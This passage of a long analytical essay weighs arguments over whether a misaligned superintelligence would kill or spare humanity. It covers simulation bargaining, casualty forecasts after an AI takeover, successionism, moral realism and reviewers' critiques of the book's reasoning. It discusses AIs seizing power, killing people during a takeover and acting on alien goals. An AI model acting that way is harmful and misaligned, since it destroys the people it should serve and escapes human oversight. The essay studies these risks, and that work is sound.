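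Soares thinks that *p*, the fraction of ways history could go from here in which humanity succeeds, might be tiny. You can be 20% confident that humanity will succeed without believing that *p* is 20%, because the outcome may already be almost settled and you may not know which way. If success would take 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, *p* is 2⁻⁷⁵ and the simulators would have to give up nearly 4 × 10²² planets, which is more than the number of stars in reach. Matolcsi replies that the simulators only have to come from a civilisation roughly like ours, perhaps one that resembled ours 200 years ago and then made better decisions. This seems a good reply, since nothing in the proposal requires the simulators to share our exact history.

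Soares also doubts that the survivors would choose to give up the planets, because they could have more fun with them themselves. Matolcsi says he would give them up, and that a few people like him would be enough. One commenter compared his promise to a child's promise to spend all his money on comics and action figures when he grows up. Matolcsi thought a rich adult probably would keep a childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his fortune on action figures.

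A more damaging objection is that AIs could run simulations too. An AI that had killed everyone and taken the universe could simulate young AIs to make its younger self confident that it could ignore people without losing anything. If AIs usually win, they have far more resources for this than the rare humans who win. Another commenter thought the simulations were a distraction from the questions that mattered, which were how likely humans were to win and how much they would offer the AI if they did.

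One strength of the proposal is that the AI only has to predict what the simulators would reward, not care about people in the right way. Matolcsi also asks for something fairly simple, which is that people stay alive and free on Earth and can raise their children there. But he doesn't consider the proposal a sure defence. An AI might find the idea too fanciful to act on. An AI in a hurry might also accept a smaller reward and kill a great many people during the takeover if that improved its chance of winning.

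Christiano mentions a related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe contains many agents who reason as you do, your decision to be kind is evidence that they'll be kind too, so you might help others in the hope that distant agents are helping you. Soares says the idea has looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has examined it closely.

### How many people a takeover would kill

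Greenblatt combines these considerations into a rough forecast. Assuming misaligned AIs have already seized practically all power, he puts the chance of human extinction within 300 years at about 25% and expects about half the people now alive to die. He defines death broadly, to include cases where an AI rewires people's brains without their consent.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
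|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth makes Earth unlivable | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the extinction cases |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if growth hasn't already killed everyone | About a quarter of people, on average |
| An AI wants people dead or drastically changed | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

The chances of extinction add up to about 25%. If people escape extinction, Greenblatt expects about 35% of them to die, which adds about 26% (0.75 × 35%) and brings the expected share of people who die to roughly half.

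The figure for industrial growth depends mostly on small motives to keep people alive. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive, either because they care or because someone else would reward them. He puts the chance that a small motive would fail at 20%. The AIs might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, or be in a high-stakes race with rivals. They might also never get round to it, just as human organisations rarely get round to very minor goals. This gives about a 68% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a small motive would exist and be enough. He also allows a 30% chance of much stronger motives, for which an AI would spend more than a thousandth of its resources, and this makes survival somewhat more likely.

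A reader of Redwood Research's version of the notes accepted the structure of this argument but put the chance of even slight caring at no more than 10 to 15%. The reader argued that making an AI care about people in a way that survived superintelligence would require so much of our alignment work to succeed that there probably wouldn't have been a takeover. Replacing the 85% with 12% lowers the chance that weak motives are enough to about 10%, so the forecast depends heavily on a number that nobody knows how to measure.

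In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that a misaligned takeover would kill more than 99% of people. He later said he felt the chance was more like a third, and then edited the comment to say perhaps 20%. He calls the later notes low-effort and doesn't think moderate disagreements about these estimates should change what anyone does, because a takeover would leave humans without power even if it killed nobody.

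His forecast is also about survival, which is easier to achieve than flourishing. He estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, but that keeping people only as digital copies might take a trillionth. An AI with just enough concern to set aside the smaller share might therefore scan everyone's brain and boil the oceans.

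## Whether a future without humans could still have value

An AI that boiled the oceans and kept no humans, even as stored copies, would leave no room for flourishing humans. The claim that such a future would also have no value is stronger. Yudkowsky wrote in 2009 that a future without goals reliably inherited from human morals would contain almost nothing of worth. Successionists disagree because they think the AI, or whatever it created, could matter as much as humans do.

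Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed us all and humans weren't the final form of intelligent life. According to the New York Times, Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Yudkowsky and Soares quote both in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page of the book's online supplement.

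A future without people could have value in several ways. The AIs might have good lives. It might be good for an AI to get what it wants, even if it feels nothing. Or an AI might create beings with good lives while doing something else.

### Variety has to be wanted

Cosmopolitanism about value is the view that a life can matter whatever kind of body or mind it belongs to. Yudkowsky and Soares say they hold this view, though it can sound like a reason to welcome AIs that replace humanity. They care about minds that run on transistors and share no human desires, and they hope humanity will build superintelligence someday. But they think that killing everyone who stands in the way of your vision of the future is how a supervillain behaves.

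They reply to the successionists that most possible minds are not cosmopolitan. An AI that doesn't care whether other perspectives exist will take the resources other beings would have needed, including any young alien civilisations it reaches. So anyone who wants a varied universe has a reason not to give such an AI control of it.

Soares illustrates this with a parable. An engineer who values complexity isn't worried about AI, because he expects an AI's goals to be complex. The AI then burns everyone for fuel and fills galaxies with puppet shows. No two puppets say the same thing, so the shows are complex in the technical sense, but nobody is watching. The AI has also taken itself apart to leave more material for puppets.

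Another engineer in the parable points out that humans would look just as single-minded to an AI that wanted titanium cubes, because we would fill the stars with happy civilisations and leave no galaxy for cubes. Soares accepts this, and has argued elsewhere that cosmopolitanism is a particular value that humans have, not an average of what every possible agent wants. If ant-like aliens were about to exterminate a gentler species, a good cosmopolitan would protect the victims rather than look for a compromise between compassion and a lack of it.

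This is a good answer to anyone who thinks tolerance requires us to welcome whatever an AI does. But the claim about "most possible minds" is another counting argument, so we can learn little from it about AIs trained on human writing, which includes many stories about befriending strange creatures.

### Whether the AIs would have good lives

Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, thinks unaligned AIs may well be conscious. Many people believe octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was something like a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different brains, it probably isn't rare. Most scientific theories of consciousness also concern how a brain processes information, which a computer could do too. Barnett can therefore imagine a civilisation of AIs that enjoy making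 paperclips.

Soares is much more doubtful. He suspects that consciousness is an accident of how humans evolved. He asks us to imagine a time machine that performs random actions, checks whether the universe is full of paperclips and, if not, resets time and tries again. The machine would steer the world as effectively as any superintelligence without thinking. By his rough guess, if people built hundreds of unrelated superintelligences, there is about a 90% chance that fewer than 1% would be conscious.

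Neither argument shows much about whether AIs would be conscious. The time machine example shows that something could steer the future without being conscious, but real AIs can't reset time, so they have to learn, plan and keep track of their own behaviour, and some of that might involve consciousness. The octopus example is evidence about animals with bodies to feed and protect. Barnett expects AIs trained to act in the physical world to face similar pressures, but nobody knows whether those pressures made animals conscious.

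Conscious AIs wouldn't necessarily have good lives. Pain guides the behaviour of many animals, so it presumably helped them survive and reproduce. A superintelligence that didn't mind suffering might build workers that feel pain if that were the most efficient way to control them. A future full of conscious AIs could then be worse than one with no conscious beings at all.

### Whether it is good for an AI to get what it wants

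Some utilitarians think satisfying a preference is good whoever has it, and some of them would include beings that feel nothing. Barnett says this makes it even harder to conclude that an AI civilisation would be worthless because its goals are arbitrary. He doesn't think a person's desire for a luxury watch is much nobler in itself than an AI's desire for a paperclip.

Even if satisfying preferences is all that matters, it isn't clear that a galaxy of paperclips would be worth much. If one AI made them all, the galaxy would contain only one satisfied being. Counting every paperclip as a separate success would give a large total, but we don't usually think a billionaire's thousandth car adds as much to the world as his first. And if the AI took itself apart to make the last few paperclips, its wish would be fulfilled with nobody left to benefit, as when heirs carry out a dead person's wishes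 about his garden.

Barnett imagines a civilisation of many AIs that each want things. That would avoid this problem, but the future's value would then depend on how many such AIs there are, and an AI that cares only about paperclips has no reason to create more such AIs than it needs.

In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano discussed the related question of when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a commentary written partly with language models, sets out his distinction between a moral patient and a good successor. A moral patient is a being whose welfare matters for its own sake, while a good successor is one we should be happy to see in charge of the future. A being can be a moral patient, as a dog is, without being a good successor.

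Christiano thinks people are too quick to treat AIs as good successors because they picture them as our children. He finds it equally realistic to picture an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe maximising its profits. The commentary objects that neither picture fits well, since corporations have no experiences and children share our biology and much of our outlook. Barnett answers that the automated PepsiCo might be conscious. If so, mistreating it would be wrong, but we could still regret that it had taken the universe.

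### Good lives as a by-product

An AI with alien goals might need workers, researchers and explorers. If they were conscious and enjoyed their work, the future would contain good lives that nobody had set out to create. Barnett expects that whether they are conscious will depend on whether conscious or unconscious workers cost less, and he sees no reason for those costs to depend on whether humans or AIs are in charge.

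Ryan Greenblatt replied that people trying to create good lives could get far more value out of the same computers than would arise by accident from AIs doing economic work. Christiano makes the same point about a successor whose goal happens to involve conscious beings. He expects little value to come of it because nobody would be trying to make those beings' lives good.

Barnett answered that happiness is just as good when pursued selfishly, and that an AI that spent its resources on its own bliss would therefore create plenty of value. Greenblatt agreed in principle but expected AIs trained by current methods to want certain outcomes rather than certain experiences.

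Suppose Greenblatt is right and an AI spends 1% of its resources on conscious workers, whose lives are a thousandth as good, for the resources they use, as the best lives possible. The future then achieves

0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵,

or a hundred-thousandth of what it could have been worth. That sounds like almost nothing. But if there are 10²² stars in reach, it is as good as filling 10¹⁷ of them with the best possible lives, which is far more good than there has ever been on Earth.

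"Almost nothing of worth" could mean a tiny share of the value that was possible, or hardly any value at all. The first doesn't imply the second, and it may apply to humans as well as AIs, since MacAskill expects humanity to achieve less than a tenth of the value of the best feasible future.

### Octopuses and other aliens

Aliens are a problem for the stronger reading. In Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide*, humans meet one alien species that eats its children and another that devotes itself to happiness. Neither inherited anything from human morals. Yet the humans want to save the alien children, which is hard to explain if a future shaped by those species would contain almost nothing of worth. One reader raised this objection under Yudkowsky's 2009 essay. Another answered that a story isn't evidence, and that its aliens were a way to explore disagreements between humans.

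The first reader agreed and made the argument without the story. To him, octopuses' lives mean much less than human lives but more than paperclips. If you disagree, you have to decide how far back along our family tree value goes. It would be strange if chimpanzees counted for nothing and *Homo erectus* for a lot, with a sharp line somewhere between them. And if evolved creatures are worth more than paperclips, some kinds of AI might be too.

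One commenter said that a civilisation of clever octopuses, with art, music and science, would be worth nothing after humans had died out, because no human would be there to value it, though it would be great for the octopuses. Another commenter imagined a switch that decides whether such a civilisation arises after our extinction or nothing ever does, and said he would pay to have the octopuses.

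He then described a series of futures in which our descendants might slowly evolve, move into computers, and later return to physical bodies built without DNA. He said he would care about them at every stage, so biological descent couldn't be what mattered to him. His opponent said he wanted a future he could enjoy living in himself, so he would care less and less about these descendants as they changed.

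I doubt anyone could argue either of them out of his position, but I suspect most people would choose the octopuses over nothing. If so, the 2009 sentence is too strong when read literally. Soares guesses that a universe run by a randomly chosen alien species would be much better than an empty one, though many times worse than one run by humans. He puts the odds at two or three to one against conscious aliens being common. He still favors the alien universe over the empty one because he thinks we might turn out to value an alien culture with a rich history even if its members felt nothing.

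He expects a misaligned AI to do much worse than aliens. Evolution shaped both aliens and humans to survive and multiply, often in societies, so our values may overlap with theirs, whereas developers select AIs for being good at whatever tasks the developers choose. The argument would be convincing if AIs learned only by playing games and proving theorems, but today's AIs also learn from human writing, which aliens would not have done.

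### A civilisation in a box

Christiano's essay includes a thought experiment about choosing aliens to succeed us. Suppose we could simulate a planet like Earth until evolution produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. We could then show its members the real world and hand it over to them. Running on computers, they would be much faster than us and would soon overtake us. Christiano thinks they might find it easier than we do to build a safe AI.

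He would hand over control only to a "nice" civilisation, meaning one that would do the same for another civilisation in its power. This is a version of the golden rule, and we also have a selfish reason to follow it, because we might be living in someone else's simulation.

The practical problems are enormous. The simulated people could put on an act if they realised someone was watching. We couldn't run their world long enough to see them simulate a third civilisation in full, so we would have to predict what they would do. The simulation might also contain as much pain as our own history. *Philosophical Cyborg* objects that Christiano leaves it unclear how anyone would measure niceness.

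Christiano would prefer to build an aligned AI even if a good successor were available, because that would keep our options open. We could still hand over the universe later, but we couldn't take it back. He treats the successor as a fallback in case alignment proves too hard. Barnett doesn't think waiting keeps options open in any neutral sense, because the people now alive would grow old and die, and a generation with different values would replace them anyway.

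The thought experiment gives little reassurance about the AIs that companies are building. As one commenter noted, we would choose the simulated civilisation because we expected to like its values, so it would effectively be aligned with us. An AI that took over by accident wouldn't have been chosen for its values.

### When the best future contains no humans

If happiness is all that matters, humans may be a poor way to produce it. *What if doing the most good = benevolent AI takeover and human extinction?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers turning the universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Its author once estimated that hedonium might hold a million times as much happiness as ordinary experience, and thinks even that could be far too low. A benevolent AI trying to maximize happiness would convert humans too, because our atoms could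 produce more happiness in another form and because we might try to reverse the process.

The post's author dislikes this conclusion and says it opposes most of their own values, but feels bound to accept it if it is correct. A commenter asked why the author trusted the feeling that happiness is good and ignored all their other feelings. The commenter had faced the same dilemma, and stopped believing that happiness was all they cared about when they realised that it meant turning their mother into hedonium.

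That is a reasonable objection to the theory, but even if the theory were true, most alien AIs still wouldn't create a valuable future. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips won't make hedonium or happy people. Filling the universe with bliss would require someone to build an AI designed to pursue bliss, which is an alignment problem with a different target.

Barnett thinks that utilitarians have no clear reason to prefer human control. Few people are utilitarians, and many of our preferences conflict with maximising happiness. For example, we like to preserve wilderness, even though animals may suffer there and we could use the land for computers running happy minds. An AI that learned our moral ideas without our attachment to wilderness might even do better by utilitarian standards. But Barnett thinks alignment is valuable for people alive today, since AIs that share human preferences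 would presumably try not to kill them.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered with a simple model. Suppose there are a million possible values and humans hold a thousand of them, including yours. An aligned AI that weighs human values equally gives yours a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI holds some number *S* of values chosen at random. It has an *S*/1,000,000 chance of holding yours, and if it does, it gives yours a weight of 1/*S*. The expected weight is

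(*S* / 1,000,000) × (1 / *S*) = 1/1,000,000.

You therefore do a thousand times better with the aligned AI, however many values the unaligned one holds. But this result assumes that the unaligned AI's values are chosen at random. If half of them came from the human thousand, your expected weight would be about 1/2,000, half of what it would be with the aligned AI.

Barnett replied that we don't know what the next generation of humans will value either. Shah said this worried him less, because he shares much more background with future people than with an unaligned AI. This is again the disagreement about what training does, because a utilitarian could tolerate an AI successor that learned its values from people, but almost certainly not one with truly alien values.

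### Worthless by whose standards

The commenters who argued about octopuses agreed on the facts but disagreed about what to care about, which raises the question of whether one of them was wrong.

Soares thinks no standard of value is built into the universe. If astronomers found sand on some planet that happened to spell out a moral code, he thinks we'd have no reason to obey it. On his view, when we call a future better or worse, we rely on standards that come in some way from human brains. "Worthless" therefore means worthless by our standards, including those we would hold after thinking more carefully.

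On this view, an AI that fills the universe with paperclips hasn't made a mistake about what is valuable, just as the alien who doesn't care about prime-numbered nests isn't mistaken about whether thirteen is prime. No neutral judge could confirm that we deserved the universe more than the AI did. If a successionist would still welcome the paperclips after full reflection, Yudkowsky and Soares can't show him that he is wrong, only check whether he has the facts right. For example, someone who looks forward to a universe full of joyful machines might change his mind if he learned that the machines would feel nothing.

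Judging the outcome by a human standard doesn't make it unimportant. Your daughter's life doesn't matter to a shark, but that is no reason for you to care about it less. By that standard, beings other than humans can also have value. A human can care about aliens who would never return the favour, just as a citizen can reject nationalism.

The claim that a future without humans would have no value is partly a prediction about what people would care about after reflection. Nobody has tested it, and the people who have thought hardest about it still disagree.

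### Whether a superintelligence would discover morality

Other philosophers are moral realists, who believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks about them. If they are right, an AI that starts with alien goals might not keep them. The hopeful argument goes like this:

1. There are moral truths.
2. A superintelligence would discover them, as it would discover truths in physics.
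3. Anyone who fully understands a moral truth has some motivation to act on it.
4. In a superintelligence, that motivation would defeat any alien goals.
5. So a superintelligence would end up doing what is right.

The third and fourth steps are the hardest to defend. A man can be convinced that he ought to give half his income to charity and still spend the money on a boat. Some philosophers would say that he isn't really convinced, or that he wants to give to charity but wants the boat more. On the first view, an AI could learn everything humans have written about ethics without being really convinced of any of it. On the second, it could be motivated to act ethically but have a stronger motive to do something else.

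Bostrom's paper gives similar answers. A superb planner might never grasp moral truths, or it might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs. It might also be so unlike us that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires. The hopeful argument has to exclude all these possibilities, so Bostrom needs only one of them to be possible.

Even a superintelligence that did what was right might not leave room for humans. If utilitarianism is true and hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible) can exist, the right act might be to turn everyone into it. So moral realism could make the no-value claim false even though humans would still die.

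Someone who expects AIs to become better than people at moral reasoning might deliberately want to let them make the important decisions. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published an essay on whether the best future is one in which AIs make most high-stakes decisions instead of us. That expectation is a reason to build an AI that cares about getting morality right, but it doesn't suggest that an AI that started out wanting paperclips would come to care about morality.

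The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a different objection to the argument for AI risk, which is that it uses "intelligence" in two senses. As they describe it, the argument combines the premise that superintelligent AI is coming and will escape human control with the premise that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think that an AI able to outwit humanity would need general intelligence like ours, which includes the ability to reflect on goals, but that an AI whose intelligence can go with any goal has only instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to given ends. If they are right, the two premises don't together support the conclusion that AI is a risk.

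Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. This seems right about the danger. An AI that was better than everyone at science, strategy and persuasion could take control whether or not it ever considered which goals were worth having. To persuade people, it would also need to understand their moral arguments very well, but it could use those arguments without accepting them. If it did reflect on its goals, it would presumably judge them by the goals it already had, so an AI that wanted to make paperclips would still approve of making them.

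Müller and Cannon's argument is still relevant to real AIs. People sometimes change what they want by thinking about it, and an AI that learned to reason from human writing may do the same. Häggström's argument requires only that a superintelligence could exist that never reasons its way out of its goals. We can't infer from that possibility how often an AI trained on human arguments would change its goals, or whether we would like the result.

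## Whether the claim is obvious

Informed people dispute nearly every step from the sentence in chapter 5 to the conclusion that the future would be worthless. Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless introduce their further arguments by saying that people often find this "bitter pill" hard to swallow, which suggests that the problem is with the people rather than the argument.

### The bitter pill

*Is there not legitimate disagreement about this premise of IABI,ED?* objects that this treats disagreement as a refusal to face bad news. The author thinks readers deserve to be treated as people who can understand an argument and want to. The author wouldn't have minded if Yudkowsky and Soares had openly assumed that an indifferent AI is fundamentally opposed to human wellbeing, said they wouldn't argue for it, and asked readers to judge the rest of the book on that basis. Instead, the author says,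 they presented an "axiom-in-argument's-clothing".

One commenter replied that no rule of good reasoning forbids pointing out a possible bias. People do avoid unpleasant conclusions, and Yudkowsky and Soares go on to give more arguments for anyone they haven't convinced. The commenter read the remark as a way of telling readers that the most important part of the argument was over, not as an accusation.

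The post's author answered that the problem is expecting all disagreement to be biased. A doctor may know that many patients deny bad news, but she shouldn't treat every request for a second opinion as denial. The commenter then asked which strong argument the book had failed to address. The author left that for another thread, and the commenter saw no point in criticising how people argue without also objecting to their arguments.

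The commenter is right that a condescending argument can still be sound. But a person can ask for a reason to believe a claim without having a counter-argument or proving the claim false.

One commenter in the thread did object that sceptics reject the premise that an AI would have alien goals. Such sceptics have not objected to the inference from alien goals to a future without us. The commenter advised asking opponents what they object to instead of guessing.

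Clara Collier also picks out the passage in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk. She writes that Yudkowsky and Soares treat their point as so "a priori obvious" that they "visibly resent being called on to defend it". She grants that they do defend it against the suggestions that an AI might find humans useful, trade with us, find a use for some altered kind of human, keep us as pets, or not care enough to kill us. She finds some of their replies good and others less convincing, but it bothers her that people already had this whole exchange in 2008.

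The argument for the non-optimality claim is a priori, so it doesn't go out of date. Its age is a better objection to the alien-goals premise, which is about what developers' methods produce, because those methods have changed completely since 2008.

### Four senses of "obvious"

People call a claim obvious for different reasons:

- **It is true by meaning.** Nobody has to check whether any bachelors are married.
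- **It is evident once you grasp the background.** Most people can't see at a glance that there is no largest prime number, but they can hardly doubt it after following Euclid's short proof.
- **It is the natural default.** You expect a stranger's lottery ticket to lose unless you hear otherwise.
- **The evidence puts it beyond reasonable doubt.** You can't tell by looking at a cigarette that smoking causes lung cancer, but decades of studies have settled it.

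Only the non-optimality claim could be obvious in the first sense, and only if an "alien" goal is defined as one whose best outcomes contain no flourishing people.

Yudkowsky appealed to the second sense in 2009. He wrote in *Value is Fragile* that the no-value claim relied on more of his earlier writing than any other statement, and that seeing it as obvious required an "immense amount of background explanation". He said that 75% of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias were relevant. His argument that a superintelligence needn't get bored, for example, relied on earlier posts about natural selection. Summarising all this background would have taken him more than a day, so he assumed that readers knew the arguments and stated the conclusion.

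This is a kinder explanation of disagreement than the bitter pill, since a writer can supply missing background. It also implies that people who have the background should mostly agree. AI safety researchers are a good test, since Collier thinks most of them probably entered the field because of Yudkowsky in one way or another. The background seems to persuade them of part of the argument. Collier reports that they widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over the world, but that they are more divided about whether this would lead to extinction, and that many doubt a single AI will rapidly become able to defeat all of humanity.

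Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, says the book argues that everyone would die, not that readers should be more than 90% sure of this. When a reader pressed him, he said that if the claim were that doom is *obvious*, the lack of consensus would be a strong reason to disbelieve it. The distinction is sensible, though Yudkowsky and Soares blur it by calling their prediction an "easy call".

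That phrase, with its comparison to a lottery ticket, fits the third sense best. But we expect a lottery ticket to lose because we know roughly how many were sold. Nobody knows the corresponding odds for an AI's goals, and the default changes with how you count the goals and what you think training does.

### Begging the question

You beg the question when you assume what you set out to prove. The logicians Gabbay and Woods include this in a list of eighteen standard fallacies, which they say people usually think of as attractive and universal mistakes. The premises of every valid deduction contain its conclusion, so that alone doesn't beg the question. For example, if all cats are mammals and Tibbles is a cat, then Tibbles is a mammal. This argument is acceptable because you can check both premises without first settling the conclusion. A useful test is therefore whether someone who doubts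 the conclusion could still have a reason to accept the premises.

The argument for non-optimality passes this test. Someone who hopes that an AI with the goal of symmetry would keep humans can still see that our atoms could form something more symmetrical.

The exclusion claim is less obvious. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a flourishing future isn't the best way to fulfil alien purposes, "So it wouldn't happen". This follows only if the AI won't settle for less than the best and has no other reason to spare us, which is what skeptics dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares say they could have ended the chapter there. Doing so would have begged the question, but they continued, so the charge is fair against the remark but not against the whole chapter.

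The alien-goals premise comes from chapter 4, and using an earlier chapter's conclusion is legitimate, though a reader who rejected chapter 4 will get nothing from chapter 5. Collier criticizes the premise differently, calling Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". They argue that AIs will have strange values partly because developers grow them through training instead of writing them line by line. Yet Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected people to write AIs by hand. At the time, he thought an AI's values would change drastically as it improved itself.

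Probability theory limits how much both facts can help. Let H be the claim that AIs will have alien goals. For someone who doesn't yet know how developers will make AIs,

P(H) = P(H | grown) × P(grown) + P(H | written) × P(written).

P(H) is an average of the two conditional probabilities, so learning that developers grow AIs can raise it only if learning the opposite would lower it. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that AIs would turn out alien either way, for different reasons, and put the two probabilities at 97% and 95%. Those numbers are consistent, but then the fact that developers grow AIs adds at most two percentage points, so most of their confidence must come from something else.

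Yudkowsky was open in 2009 about leaving out most of the argument for the no-value claim. He also appealed to the reader's own values when he described a future "whose loss you wouldn't mourn". That appeal works for readers who hold the values he assumed, but it would beg the question against a successionist, who might mourn its loss a great deal.

### What the reviewers concluded

Collier, MacAskill and three other reviewers take the risk of an AI takeover seriously, but none thinks the book proves the claim in its title. They disagree about what its argument is missing.

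Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, calls the book's case vivid and intriguing, "but not a knockdown argument". The three questions are how hard it is to align a superintelligence, whether a misaligned one could defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds it. He also shows how little analogies settle. Yudkowsky and Soares say that superintelligence is harder to handle than nuclear weapons, because nuclear weapons don't copy or improve themselves. Kraus answered in December 2025 that nuclear weapons descend from lethal explosives, whereas the precursors of superintelligence had so far been mostly fairly harmless chat assistants.

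Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, liked the book much more. He thinks its first two parts are the best explanation of the basic case for a general audience, and he would happily recommend it. But he complains that Yudkowsky and Soares move between the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds a superintelligence with techniques like today's and the claim in the title, which leaves out the condition about techniques. The second claim follows from the first only if nothing important changes before somebody builds a superintelligence. Shlegeris rejects that assumption and says the book has almost nothing about it. Superintelligence could be decades away, and by then researchers may have had years of practice with powerful AIs that sometimes do harmful things nobody intended.

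Collier is the harshest of the five. She thinks the book is less coherent than Yudkowsky's old blog posts and recommends that newcomers read those instead. She objects most to its lack of a defence of fast takeoff, the idea that AI will jump quickly from below human ability to far above it. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. She disagrees because she thinks gradual progress would give people more than one try at aligning dangerous systems and let them learn from weaker ones.

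MacAskill was disappointed with the arguments, although he hadn't expected to find them very convincing. He calls the risk of an AI takeover "high, but not extremely high" (for example, 1% to 40%). His own estimate is between 1% and 10%, depending on the definition. He favours trying many partial remedies at once, including ways to slow AI development at the critical time, and he worries that readers who see a global ban as the only hope will give up on these remedies.

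*The title is reasonable*, a LessWrong post, in effect answers Shlegeris. It points out that the book's claim is fairly narrow, because it covers only AIs built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. Expecting that understanding to improve enormously is therefore compatible with the claim. This is a good defence, but the more improvement the condition excludes, the less we can learn from the claim about the AIs people will actually build.

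*The title is reasonable* is less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares but argues that the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is probably true. In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the title doesn't express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting to a friend who is about to drink poison that he will die, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save him.

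The post's author does think the book should have explained where its confidence comes from. MIRI ran workshops where mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, tried to work out how to build an AI that lets people correct its mistakes. None of them found a really good idea. Harms likewise says the authors' pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none. These failures are evidence that alignment is hard, though outsiders can't easily weigh that evidence. They therefore support the premise that an AI would have alien goals, but have little bearing on whether such an AI would leave room for us.

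Rob Bensinger, who defended the book against MacAskill, told Shlegeris that MIRI cares far more about whether people agree that the situation is crazy and that governments should get involved than about whether they put the risk at 20% to 50% or much higher. Shlegeris said that Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to emphasise a much stronger claim, so reviewers could reasonably respond to that claim.

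### Multiplying the premises

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reached the lowest estimate of the five by listing ways to avoid disaster. His review gives a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents. If somebody does, he gives a 70% chance that ordinary training aligns them well enough. If it doesn't, he gives a 70% chance that better methods will, then a 60% chance that people see a near miss and shut the AIs down, and finally a 20% chance that the AIs can't defeat us. Disaster requires all five to fail:

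0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026, or 2.6%.

He still considers this an insane risk, since he thinks it makes you more likely to die from misaligned AI than in a car accident, but this is a much weaker claim than "everyone dies".

Yudkowsky calls this way of reasoning the multiple stage fallacy. The main example in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* is a forecast from August 2015 by the statistician Nate Silver. He divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him at most a 50% chance of passing each one, which multiplies to less than 2%. By late March Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of winning the nomination. Silver's figures for the last two stages implied at most 25%.

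Silver knew that the chance he gave each stage should assume that Trump had passed the earlier ones. The difficulty is imagining how much those successes would change your mind. Suppose there is an even chance that a candidate is strong, with a 90% chance at each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. At the start, he has a 50% chance of passing any given stage, so careless multiplication gives him less than 2% for all six. The correct figure is

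½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%.

Once he has passed four stages, he is almost certainly strong, and his chance of passing the other two is 81%.

Arbital lists other ways to go wrong when estimating an outcome's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. There may be several routes to the same outcome, so not every stage has to happen. People also tend to choose middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. Yudkowsky calls the approach a "doomed methodology" and concludes that people shouldn't try it.

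But multiplying probabilities is a valid method. For any A, B and C, the probability that all three happen is P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B). Yudkowsky once called a blog post an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the multiple-stage fallacy because of how it broke the chance of cryonics working (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) into steps. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger, jefftk, accepted that people can misuse the method but defended using it. After readers criticised his original estimate, he had made a new one that left out steps he thought very likely to succeed.

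Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and said he had avoided it by assuming at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed. He added that people also make the opposite error of forgetting that a conclusion with many premises needs all of them to be true. Harms doubts that he adjusted the later probabilities enough. If ordinary training had failed to align an AI, we would have learned that alignment is harder than Bentham's Bulldog thinks, so better methods would be more likely to fail too. Lowering their chance of success from 70% to 30% raises his estimate from 2.6% to about 6%. If people in that world were also only 30% likely to shut the AIs down, the estimate would rise to about 11%.

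Harms also says the five stages leave out some routes to disaster. One person might use an obedient AI to build a biological weapon, or people might gradually lose influence to AIs that never attack anyone. Bentham's Bulldog hadn't overlooked such routes, since he separately puts the chance of AI disasters other than a misaligned takeover at about 8%. These routes matter for the claim in the book's title, but not for whether an AI with alien goals would leave room for us.

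The same trick can make survival look unlikely. Harms points out that a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years implies a 63% chance of extinction (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Bensinger came close to doing this in his reply to MacAskill. He listed several things he thought MacAskill's optimism required, and said it would be hard to be more than 90% confident in all of them, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. He denied that this was the multiple stage fallacy. MacAskill replied that he didn't believe several of the things on the list.

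The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss the risk in terms of "survival stories", which are ways humanity might survive. In one, AIs become extremely powerful but don't destroy us because we succeed in aligning them. Disaster requires every survival story to fail, so each story you add to the list lowers the estimated risk, whereas each item you add to a list of things that must go right raises it. Neither kind of list is a fallacy, but anyone who makes only one of them should be suspicious of the result.

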